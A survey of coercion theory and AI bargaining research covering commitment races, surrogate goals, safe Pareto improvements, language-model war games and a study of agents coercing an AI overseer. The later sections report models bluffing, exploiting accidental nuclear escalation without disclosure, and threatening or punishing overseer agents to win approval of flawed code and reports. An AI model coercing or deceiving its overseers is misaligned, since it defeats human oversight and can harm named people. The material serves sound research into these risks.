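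In the threat game, a target that always refuses gets 1 if the coercer leaves it alone and −4 if the coercer wrongly expects it to comply and commits to punishing it. If the coercer makes this mistake with probability *e*, the target averages 1 − 5*e*, so refusing is worthwhile if *e* is below 0.2, which is also the target's critical risk. If punishment would leave the target with −99, *e* has to be below 1 per cent. A policy of refusal is therefore hardest to justify against the most severe threats, because even a coercer that predicts well may make this mistake too often.

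Some coercers threaten everyone without trying to predict who will refuse. A blackmailer who sends the letter to everybody gains $1,000 from each payer and loses $1,000,000 on each refuser, so she makes money only if fewer than about one person in a thousand refuses. In the threat game, the limit is one in ten. A small minority of refusers could therefore protect everyone else by making indiscriminate threats unprofitable, but if the coercer misjudged how many there were, only the refusers would suffer the punishment.

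Refusal also fails against a coercer that has already bound itself to punish whatever the target's policy. The two then end up in the cell of the table with −9 and −4. Each can argue that its own policy was fixed, so the other should have chosen a different one.

### Schwarz's objection

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms after the editors rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a blackmailer who demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet about something that would ruin you. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable but imperfect predictor, and you are certain you will never face a similar threat again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. It doesn't matter that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, because you are already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Lewis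 had made much the same objection to Gauthier's argument for carrying out a failed threat.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who follow their theory end up richer. Whether they do depends on which agents one compares. If a blackmailer faces 100,000 payers and 100,000 refusers, and mistakes 0.09 per cent of the refusers for payers, then all the payers get letters and lose $100 million in total, while 90 refusers get letters and lose $90 million in total. The refusers do better as a group, but a refuser who gets a letter loses a thousand times as much as a payer who gets one. Schwarz concedes that refusers may do better on a population average. He thinks a better test is how well a theory handles a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, but admits that he can't prove this.

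Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand. They say they have not found a precise definition of fairness. Schwarz objects that they have no independent way to identify fair problems, so the comparison may count only the cases that suit their theory. He adds that the theory asks an agent to imagine a mathematical function giving an output it does not give, and that nobody has a good account of what would follow from such an impossible supposition.

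Schwarz also proposes a simpler way to make an agent resist blackmail, which is to give it some pride. If the target in the threat game valued defiance at more than 4, it would prefer refusing and being punished to complying, and ordinary causal reasoning would lead it to refuse. A coercer that knew this would not threaten it. In Schelling's terms, the target's announcement that it will refuse would be a warning rather than a threat. The drawback is that a threat made by mistake still does harm, because the target refuses and is punished. The same is true of an agent that follows functional decision theory.

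### Threats and hard bargains

A policy of refusing threats requires a way to recognise them. Suppose a house is worth $15,000 to its owner and $20,000 to a buyer. The owner says she will sell for $19,000 or not at all. If she turned down $18,000, she would give up a profit of $3,000, and the buyer would lose a good purchase. By Schelling's definition, this is a threat, because she would prefer not to carry it out once the buyer had refused, but most people would call it hard bargaining. A buyer who refused every such demand would miss many purchases he would have been glad to make.

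One could instead count something as a threat only if it would leave the target worse off than if the coercer had never approached him. This test works well for blackmail but less well for the house sale. The buyer loses nothing he already had if the sale falls through, unless he gave up his old home because the owner had led him to expect a reasonable price, in which case someone has to decide what he was entitled to expect.

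Some schemes for extracting money involve no threat. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A truthful predictor sends her a letter only if either the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000, or it is infested and she won't. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because payment would be good news about the house. Causal and functional decision theory recommend keeping the money, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

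### The commitment race

If a rigid party beats a flexible one, whether it is the coercer or the target, each side has a reason to become rigid first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this could be disastrous for advanced AI systems. He was writing about "consequentialists", his term for agents that consider only the expected consequences of their acts and ignore how the situation arose. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and will give in to any threat that is credible enough.

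Suppose two of them have to divide 10 units. If neither commits, they take 5 each. Either can lock in a demand for 7, which leaves 3 for an opponent that hasn't committed. If both lock in the demand before seeing what the other has done, they fight, and each ends up with −10. If the other locks in with probability *q*, locking in yields 7 − 17*q* on average and waiting yields 5 − 2*q*, so locking in is better whenever *q* is below 2/15, or about 13 per cent. If each locks in with that probability, neither can gain by changing its behaviour. They fight about once in 56 encounters, and each averages about 4.7, less than the 5 each would get if neither could commit.

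An agent can count as committing first even if the other acted earlier, as long as it commits before it learns, or works out, what the other has committed to. Thinking longer would help it choose a wiser commitment, but might also lead it to discover that the other is already bound, which would give it a reason to submit. Kokotajlo therefore expects these agents to commit much too early, while they still know little about each other. A general policy of refusing all threats doesn't avoid the problem, because it amounts to making many commitments at once.

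His main example is of two AI systems that each resolve to resist bullying and punish it heavily. The first regards any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as bullying, and the second uses the Nash bargaining solution. Both are respectable mathematical definitions of a fair bargain, but they can give different answers. Suppose the two systems have 100 units to share, and the first can use all of them but the second can use only 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains and gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which means about 67 for the first and 33 for the second. If the first insists on 67 and the second on 50, each sees the other as the bully, and they end up in a war that both had meant to prevent.

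People seldom end up in wars of this kind when they bargain, and Kokotajlo considers whether the same would be true of AI systems. He thinks they may be able to bind themselves much more easily, since they could change their own code. They may also be harder to retaliate against and care less about their reputations. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, but had no way to commit herself to doing it. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, though he added in 2020 that he thought they were one of the most important things to think about.

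### Proposed remedies

A target can refuse at random some of the time instead of always. In the threat game, threatening certain punishment stops being worthwhile once the target refuses slightly more than one time in ten. If the coercer knows the target will do this, it has no reason to commit to the threat. Against a coercer that has already committed, the target loses about 0.4 on average, compared with 4 if it always refuses. The target must still commit to refusing at this rate, because once it faces a credible threat, it would do better to comply every time.

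The same method works for unfair demands. Suppose two parties must agree on how to divide 10 units or get nothing, and one of them thinks an equal split is fair. If the other demands 7, the first can accept with a probability just below 5/7, so the other gets slightly less than 5 on average. If the other demands only 5.5, the first accepts about 91 per cent of the time, so a small disagreement about fairness seldom ruins the deal. The policy can discourage a greedy demand only if the other side knows about it before committing itself.

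A waiting period could help when two sides make commitments without knowing each other's. Each side would announce its commitment but could withdraw it after seeing the other's, so incompatible demands would come to light before either became binding. But someone would have to stop both sides from secretly binding themselves in the meantime, and each might hold back its real demand until the last moment.

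In April 2025, the online essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an artificial superintelligence could escape the race by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. The much weaker revised claim was that if both sides race and their demands overlap only slightly, the proposed method could keep that overlap from leading to disaster.

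DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, looks for remedies that don't require the parties to agree on what is fair. These remedies would change how the parties bargain so that all of them end up better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, a party could adopt a surrogate goal so that a threat does less harm if it is carried out.

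## Surrogate goals that limit the harm of a carried-out threat, 2017 to 2026

Even skilled bargainers misjudge each other, so some threats will fail and some coercers will carry them out. A surrogate goal is meant to make the punishment harmless when this happens. A principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) gives the agent an extra goal that the principal doesn't share. Coercers can then threaten that goal instead of something the principal values.

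According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, while he was at the Center, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* introduced the term in 2017 with an example. Alice values money, but values her life more, and expects Bob to threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her values so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres wide. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses and he carries out the threat, she is horrified but survives.

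People can't easily change what they care about, though Baumann wondered whether outrage at flag burning might be a similar case in humans. He thought surrogate goals would suit AI systems better, since designers could build them in from the start.

### Burning money instead of doing harm

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses a more practical goal. Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. Carrying out either threat would cost her $100, but burning the money would not harm Bob.

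In the numerical threat game, the surrogate goal changes only one of the principal's payoffs.

| Outcome | Coercer | Agent's own valuation | Principal, ordinary threat | Principal, surrogate threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent complies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent refuses and the coercer relents | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent refuses and the coercer punishes | −9 | −4 | −4 | 1 |

The agent's critical risk is still 0.2, so it complies in the same cases as before. Suppose the coercer has bound itself to punish refusals, and one threat in twenty fails. The coercer averages 0.5 with either threat. The principal averages 0.05 × (−4) = −0.2 with the ordinary threat and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 with the surrogate. If the ordinary punishment would leave the principal with −1,000, and the agent rated the burning as equally bad, the principal's averages would be −50 and 0.05.

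The principal still gives up whatever the coercer demanded in the other nineteen cases. A surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion.

The agent has to care about the burning for its own sake. If it used the principal's payoffs, refusing would be worth 1 whether or not the coercer burned the money, so it would always refuse. A coercer that foresaw this would go back to the adverts.

When carrying out either threat would hurt the coercer equally, the coercer has no reason to choose the harmless one. The principal can make the surrogate threat slightly less damaging for the coercer to carry out. If the burning left the coercer with −8 instead of −9, the surrogate threat would be worth 0.55 to the coercer on average, compared with 0.5 for the adverts. Alternatively, the agent could become slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a coercer may overlook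 the surrogate goal and make an ordinary threat anyway, which the agent would then resist more than its principal wanted.

A policy of refusing all threats worsens the coercer's prospects, so the coercer may punish the target for adopting the policy or hurry to commit first. A surrogate goal gives the coercer little reason to do either because it leaves the coercer's prospects about the same. The principal also doesn't have to estimate how strong the coercer's position is, as it would if it offered a fixed sum to be left alone.

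### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. Two principals who expect their agents to end up in a costly fight could seek one by agreeing on a compromise beforehand, but they may disagree about what would happen without it. If each expects the other's agent to back down, neither will accept an even split.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) found a way around this disagreement. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a representative whose judgment it trusts more than its own. A representative can demand the desert or yield it, and can send an army or only the country's leader. An unarmed country facing an armed one gets −5 whatever it demands, and the armed one gets 5. Sending an army is better whatever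 the other side does, so both representatives will send one. If both also demand the desert, the countries go to war.

The parliaments can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. Each cell below gives Aliceland's payoff first, then Bobbesia's.

| Choices | Real payoffs with armies | Real payoffs without armies | Payoffs the representatives must use without armies |
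|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Aliceland demands, Bobbesia yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields, Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The first and last columns are identical, so the representatives face the same strategic problem as before and should make the same choices. Whatever they choose, each country gets at least as much as it would have got with armies, and both gain 4 if the representatives clash.

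The new instructions are an improvement even if the parliaments don't know how likely a clash is. If they knew that each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, they could work out that the chance of war was 1 in 16 and that the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

To state the condition formally, write Γ for the original game and Γˢ for the game that the principals tell their representatives to play. Π(Γ) is the outcome when the representatives play Γ, and **u** gives the principals' real payoffs from an outcome. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

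**u**(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

where the inequality has to hold for every principal. An ordinary comparison of averages would allow a change that usually helps but sometimes hurts, and this condition rules that out.

Checking the condition requires assumptions about how representatives play, and Oesterheld and Conitzer make two. The first is that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such options doesn't affect their play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of each player's payoffs. The second assumption can fail where names matter. Schelling observed that people often coordinate on an option because it stands out, and an unarmed demand may not stand out as an armed one does.

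Each country's instructions must also depend on the other's. If Aliceland left its army at home regardless, Bobbesia could send one and collect 5. Programs that read each other's code solve this, because each can play the modified game if the other's program is analogous and otherwise demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement has a program equilibrium that implements it, as long as ordinary play gives each side at least what its opponent can't prevent it from getting.

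Sometimes one principal can make a safe improvement by changing only its own representative's goals and options. Using a surrogate goal against a single coercer is nearly an example of this.

### Reducing real losses with payments

The representatives in the desert example have to act on payoffs that their parliaments know to be false. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study agreements in which the players keep their real goals. They use a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. Conceding is always worse for him than swerving, so he never does it.

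The drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and to follow a contract that sets their actions and payments based on their answers. If the first writes "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays him 3, which leaves the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the contract |
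|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| The first dares, the second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| The first swerves, the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The contract moves every payoff halfway to 5. This keeps the strategic problem the same, so each driver should expect the same choices as before and prefer the contract. Because the contract uses real payoffs, it leaves some of the danger in place. If it made a crash harmless, the drivers would have less reason to swerve.

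Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested such payments in randomly generated games and found that they made safe improvements considerably more common and larger than earlier methods did. If the players can also make contracts with an outsider who bets on the result, improvements become possible in nearly every game in which the players' interests aren't completely opposed.

### Getting the coercer to use the surrogate

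A coercer will threaten the surrogate goal only if it believes the agent cares about that goal. Baumann noticed that once Alice dislikes platinum spheres, she has good reason to hide it, because telling people exposes her to threats. She should therefore announce the change before she makes it. If Bob thinks the announcement is a trick, he will threaten her life instead, and she is no worse off than before as long as she still responds to death threats as she did before the change.

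People usually learn what others value by watching what they do. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann explains that this makes surrogate goals hard to demonstrate. An agent that often acts to stay alive shows that it values survival. To demonstrate a surrogate goal of preventing spheres, it would have to spend resources preventing them, which its principal would consider a waste. An agent that cared about spheres only when someone made them as a threat would waste less, but it would have to tell threats apart from ordinary trade. Baumann hopes that AI systems can avoid this trade-off by letting others inspect their goals directly.

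An inspected agent must also keep its surrogate goal. Once Alice really cares about spheres, she has a reason to protect them with a second surrogate goal, or to delete the first. Yudkowsky thought this defeated the idea. Baumann replied that Alice could commit to no further changes, for instance by valuing her new goals for their own sake, though he admitted that this might not be satisfactory.

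The surrogate goal also has to be about as attractive to threaten as the original goal. If it is harder to threaten, coercers will ignore it, and if it is much easier, they will make more threats. This balance can shift over time. For example, death threats are illegal and making platinum spheres isn't, but a platinum shortage could make the spheres impractical. Coercers may also threaten both goals at once to increase the pressure. Baumann therefore preferred a surrogate with no upper limit on how bad the outcome can be, such as one where larger spheres are worse, so that a coercer who wants a stronger threat can threaten to make a larger sphere.

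Surrogate goals are also harder to use when a threat has several targets. A threat to kill Alice puts pressure on her relatives too. If each of them has adopted a different surrogate goal, no single surrogate threat puts pressure on all of them, and a coercer may again find the death threat more useful.

### The price of private information

The principal can't set the balance exactly if it doesn't know how costly each threat would be for the coercer. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this with two numbers that only the coercer knows. Carrying out a threat against the original goal is worth θ_O to the coercer, and carrying one out against the surrogate is worth θ_S. The coercer threatens the surrogate if θ_S is larger. Write *p* for the probability that the coercer carries out its threat and *T* for the harm this does to the original goal. The surrogate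 goal then saves the principal, on average,

*p* × *T* × P(θ_S > θ_O).

But whenever θ_S is larger, the coercer has a cheaper threat and can bargain for more. If the two sides reach the Nash bargaining solution, the principal's average loss from this is

α × E[max(θ_S − θ_O, 0)] / 2,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is.

In Baumann's example, both numbers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the principal can choose how much more attractive the surrogate is on average. The table uses a *p* of 5 per cent, a *T* of 100 and an α of 1.

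| Average advantage of the surrogate to the coercer | Share of threats deflected | Harm avoided | Bargaining loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 76% | 3.8 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 92% | 4.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 98% | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

Without private information, making the surrogate slightly more attractive to threaten would deflect every threat. Here the principal does best by making it much more attractive, even though it must then accept somewhat worse bargains and several per cent of threats still target the original goal. If *T* were 10 instead of 100, the principal would be worse off with any of the table's four choices than with no surrogate goal. The method is therefore best suited to severe threats, for which a policy of refusal is also hardest to justify.

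### Whether cheap conflict makes people bargain harder

The numerical game assumed that the agent responds to the surrogate threat as it would to the ordinary one. Kovarik doubts that this will last, an objection the Center on Long-Term Risk takes up in its 2026 research agenda. Once principals know that surrogates have made failed threats harmless, they have a reason to send tougher agents. In the game, a principal whose agent refuses every surrogate threat gets 1 each time instead of an average of 0.05. But a coercer that expects this will go back to the ordinary threat, and the tougher agent will refuse that too, leaving its principal with −4.

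Even if nobody plans it, agents that resist threats will spread if principals copy whichever agents have done well, as long as coercers keep threatening the surrogate. Kovarik expects surrogate goals to work in some settings, but to achieve roughly what people could already achieve with contracts and some openness about their intentions.

The natural reply is that the agent should commit to responding as it would have if surrogate goals didn't exist, but a coercer may have no way to check what that response would have been. Oesterheld accepts part of the objection. In a remark the Center quotes, he says it would be a problem if he spent twenty years making decisions differently because he knew his AI would eventually have a surrogate goal.

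The Center distinguishes two requirements an agent might have to meet. "Participation independence" requires it to make the same demands as it would if the other side had refused to take part in the scheme. "Foreknowledge independence" requires it to make the same demands as it would if it had known about that refusal before setting them. Suppose an agent demands 60 per cent of a disputed resource whether or not its opponent takes part, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known that the opponent would refuse. It meets the first requirement but fails the second, because the prospect of a harmless conflict has already raised its demand.

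If the second requirement is necessary, it matters whether the agent adopts the surrogate goal before the demands are set. An agent that already has the goal fears the surrogate punishment and will consider it when setting demands, whereas a principal that sets the demands first knows the punishment will be harmless and has no such reason for restraint. The Center hasn't settled which requirement is needed.

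The parties may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt, recreating the bargaining problem they wanted to avoid. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies agents that have probabilistic beliefs about each other. As the Center summarises the result, under certain assumptions each agent will want to use an improvement that leaves it no worse off than if it had given in completely. These strong assumptions are that the agents commit simultaneously, can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments, and don't expect an opponent that stays out of the scheme to punish them for joining it.

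Another limitation is that a safe improvement is better than some default way of playing, but not necessarily better than everything else a principal could do. Aliceland gains by accepting the modified game instead of sending its representative with an army, but it might gain more by irrevocably committing to demand the desert.

### Testing the idea on language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give surrogate goals to agents based on large language models. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The company's ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and its surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas.

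They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples, so that it responds to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure has the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and respond to the translation. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
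- A variant of this procedure uses a model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the translation step.

The separate conversations matter because a model that knows it is facing a surrogate threat may realize that no real harm will follow and refuse. In the three-step procedure, the model that makes the final decision sees only an ordinary threat.

The researchers sampled each model twenty times per scenario and compared how often it gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step procedure was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while the simple prompt altered them noticeably. Models fine-tuned on their own earlier answers did better than those fine-tuned on answers from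 the stronger GPT-4.

A principal wouldn't want its agent to go out of its way to save banknotes when nobody is making a threat. To test for this, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which no one made a threat but the agent could prevent money from burning.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
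| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10 points |

On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse, apparently because the model refused to answer more questions, but GPT-4 had no such drop. The researchers favour the three-step procedure overall because it handles surrogate threats nearly as well as fine-tuning does and has fewer side effects.

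The experiments had to start from partly artificial behaviour. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made matching their responses trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones. The researchers rewrote the prompts until the models gave more varied answers and mostly ignored pointless threats, so the results don't show how an unprompted agent would treat either kind of threat. GPT-3.5, the only model they fine-tuned, refused to translate many of the threats, which left usable three-step results for it in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. They did the fine-tuning in April 2024, and the models they tested were far behind the leading ones by the time the paper appeared.

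The agents could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. A real business might answer hostile adverts with its own adverts, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. No coercer chose which threat to make, so the experiments also don't test whether a coercer would believe in the surrogate goal or find a way to exploit it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future studies could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

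## How AI agents issue threats and respond to them, 2024 to 2026

In the surrogate-goal experiments, language models only responded to threats that researchers supplied, but in war games they can make threats themselves. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put several models into simplified conflicts where their options ranged from negotiating trade agreements to using nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all the models showed statistically significant escalation early on, though they chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts and were significantly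 affected by changes to the scenario.

Both studies were about how far the models escalated. But a model can escalate without demanding anything from its opponent, so we can learn little about coercion from escalation alone.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) distinguished what a model announced from what it did. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns.

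On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The signal included a statement of what the model was about to do and a conditional statement, which could be a threat. The model picked its action from a list of thirty, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time, and the models did not have to do what they had announced.

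Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation. It went further than it had signalled in 70 per cent of its middle-level actions and 60 per cent of its highest-level actions. Payne considers this a sophisticated strategy, and Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline. But the strategy was a poor way to coerce, because a target can't give in to avoid harm it doesn't expect. Claude won these games mostly by taking territory, which is closer to brute force than to coercion.

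In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced restraint and then acted with restraint. Its opponents relied on these statements in deciding to attack. It lost all four of these games against other models, even though it had greater nuclear capability than they did. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight.

### What the threats achieved

Payne counted how often an opponent de-escalated after a threat or a nuclear move.

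| What the model did | Number | Opponent then de-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Made an explicit conditional threat | 285 | 27% |
| Took a nuclear-level action, including signalling | 268 | 25% |
| Used nuclear weapons or went further | 28 | 14% |

(Elsewhere he gives 18 per cent for the last of these.) He concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred and more often provoked counter-escalation.

In this count, a threat fails if the opponent stays where it was. That is reasonable for a compellent threat, which demands a change, but a threat to strike if the opponent advances further has worked if the opponent then stops. The 73 per cent of conditional threats counted as failures may therefore include some successful deterrence. The rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened. The threats achieved almost nothing if that happened a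 quarter of the time, but a good deal if it happened only 5 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2 made 241 of the conditional threats and Claude made 34. GPT-5.2 often failed to act on its threats, and Claude described it as a systematic bluffer when playing against it. Yet GPT-5.2's threats led to de-escalation 27 per cent of the time, and Claude's 29 per cent. Payne argues that the difference in credibility affected how opponents judged the two models, and so who won. He adds that in the few cases where deterrence worked, the model making the threat had already shown that it would act.

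Relying on an opponent's record could also be disastrous. In a game limited to twenty turns, GPT-5.2 held back for the first eighteen. On the nineteenth it was losing, and Gemini predicted that it was bluffing again and would attack conventionally. GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which a rule about accidents turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini's prediction fit GPT-5.2's record but did not allow for the deadline. The known last turn removed the reason to protect a reputation for restraint, much as a known last town in Selten's story of the chain store removes the reason to protect a reputation for fighting.

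Payne also claims that high mutual credibility made conflict faster. His evidence is the three games in which a model played itself, and their results differ too much to support a general claim about credibility. Two copies of Claude, which found each other highly credible, reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, and their game ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible, but in forty turns neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The two copies of Gemini distrusted each other and reached the nuclear level on the first turn.

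### How much the rules of the game explain

A model that chose a more escalatory action than its opponent took territory from it in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Schelling thought coercion needed some common interest, and under these rules the models had very little beyond avoiding a final nuclear exchange. A model that complied with a threat lost territory and had no assurance of getting anything in return. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. Their most accommodating move was to return to the positions they held before the crisis, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of their actions.

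The rules also meant that, until one side had used a nuclear weapon, threatening the enemy's cities gained no more territory than threatening its forces. This rule may have contributed to the finding that credibility came from action.

Payne describes the signals in one place as a way to communicate within a turn, but in his detailed account of the procedure, each model sees its opponent's signal only on the next turn. If the detailed account is right, a model learned of an announced strike only after it had happened, when it was too late to comply, and only the conditional statements about later turns could have worked as threats.

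The post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, on the online forum LessWrong, criticises the simulation's accident rule. Each time a model took a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more extreme, but never with a milder one. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them because of accidents. The post also objects to news coverage of the finding that nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games. That figure counts every game in which either side used a nuclear weapon at least once, whereas no model used them in more than about 11 per cent of its actions.

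The accidents are relevant to brinkmanship because opponents treated them as deliberate. In each of the 46 accidents, the simulation changed a model's action and notified only that model. The models could have told their opponents that the escalation was unintended, but none did, and some planned to exploit the impression that they were reckless.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a war game designed by analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States. AI players ran two nuclear states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The states avoided war, and did so again when the analysts gave Red additional tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

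They suggest that the objectives a game gives its players may explain the escalation better than any tendency in the models. But they made only a few runs, and their players could also invent moves instead of choosing from a list, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's games mattered. They propose testing one model in one scenario a few hundred times, varying the objectives and the freedom to invent moves separately. The objective is likely to matter a great deal for the study of coercion, because a state that wants nothing from its neighbour has no reason to threaten it.

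Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings. He expected newer models to soon replace the three he tested, and all three now have successors. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed. The games are good evidence that language models can make conditional threats and reason about whether an opponent is bluffing, but weak evidence of how often such threats would work elsewhere.

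### Coercing an AI overseer

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, measured coercion against a baseline. They knew of no earlier study devoted to coercion between AI agents. In three of their settings, one agent needed another to approve something that it had good reason to reject:

- A business proposal that an overseer checked against a data protection policy.
- Computer code with a known type of security flaw.
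- A draft research report that was supposed to follow a plan registered in advance.

In some runs, the researchers told the first agent to get approval by coercion and gave it tools for doing so. Some tools threatened or disrupted the overseer's work, and others raised the risk of financial or reputational harm to a named person. The overseer learned of these consequences through system alerts, so it had evidence that the first agent could carry out its threats. In the baseline runs, the first agent made the same request without being told to influence the overseer.

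| Task | Change in approvals when told to coerce | Change in approvals when the agent tried to coerce |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection review | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Code review | +14 points | About +30 points |
| Research report review | +9 points | About +30 points |
| All three together | +6 points | +15 points |

The first column of results includes agents that refused to coerce. The second excludes them, along with runs that broke the instructions, which makes its comparison with the baseline less reliable. Smith and colleagues used a statistical method that avoids some of this problem and estimated the average effect of trying to coerce at 9.5 points, or perhaps 6 after a further correction.

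Both columns probably overstate what the threats achieved, because a baseline run ended with the overseer's first decision, while a coercer could keep trying after a rejection and so give the overseer more chances to approve. Deception was far more effective, raising approvals by 31 points across all the runs in which the researchers asked for it.

The models differed sharply in how often they made threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run, and in 64 to 91 per cent of runs they used a tool that put the named person at greater risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 95 per cent of the time. Across these settings and a fourth, in which two agents negotiated a meeting time, Claude Opus 4.6 made threats in only 17 of 2,221 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. All were threats to write a negative review or report about the other agent. Both models used a punitive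 tool in about a quarter of their runs, but almost always for the barely coercive purpose of recording that the code review was holding up a release.

Across the three approval tasks, coercers used their tools to punish the target in 65 per cent of runs and made a conditional threat in 54 per cent. A first punishment can make the threat of another credible, as Scott's shelling of Vera Cruz did. But it can also lead the target to expect punishment whatever it does, which gives it less reason to comply.

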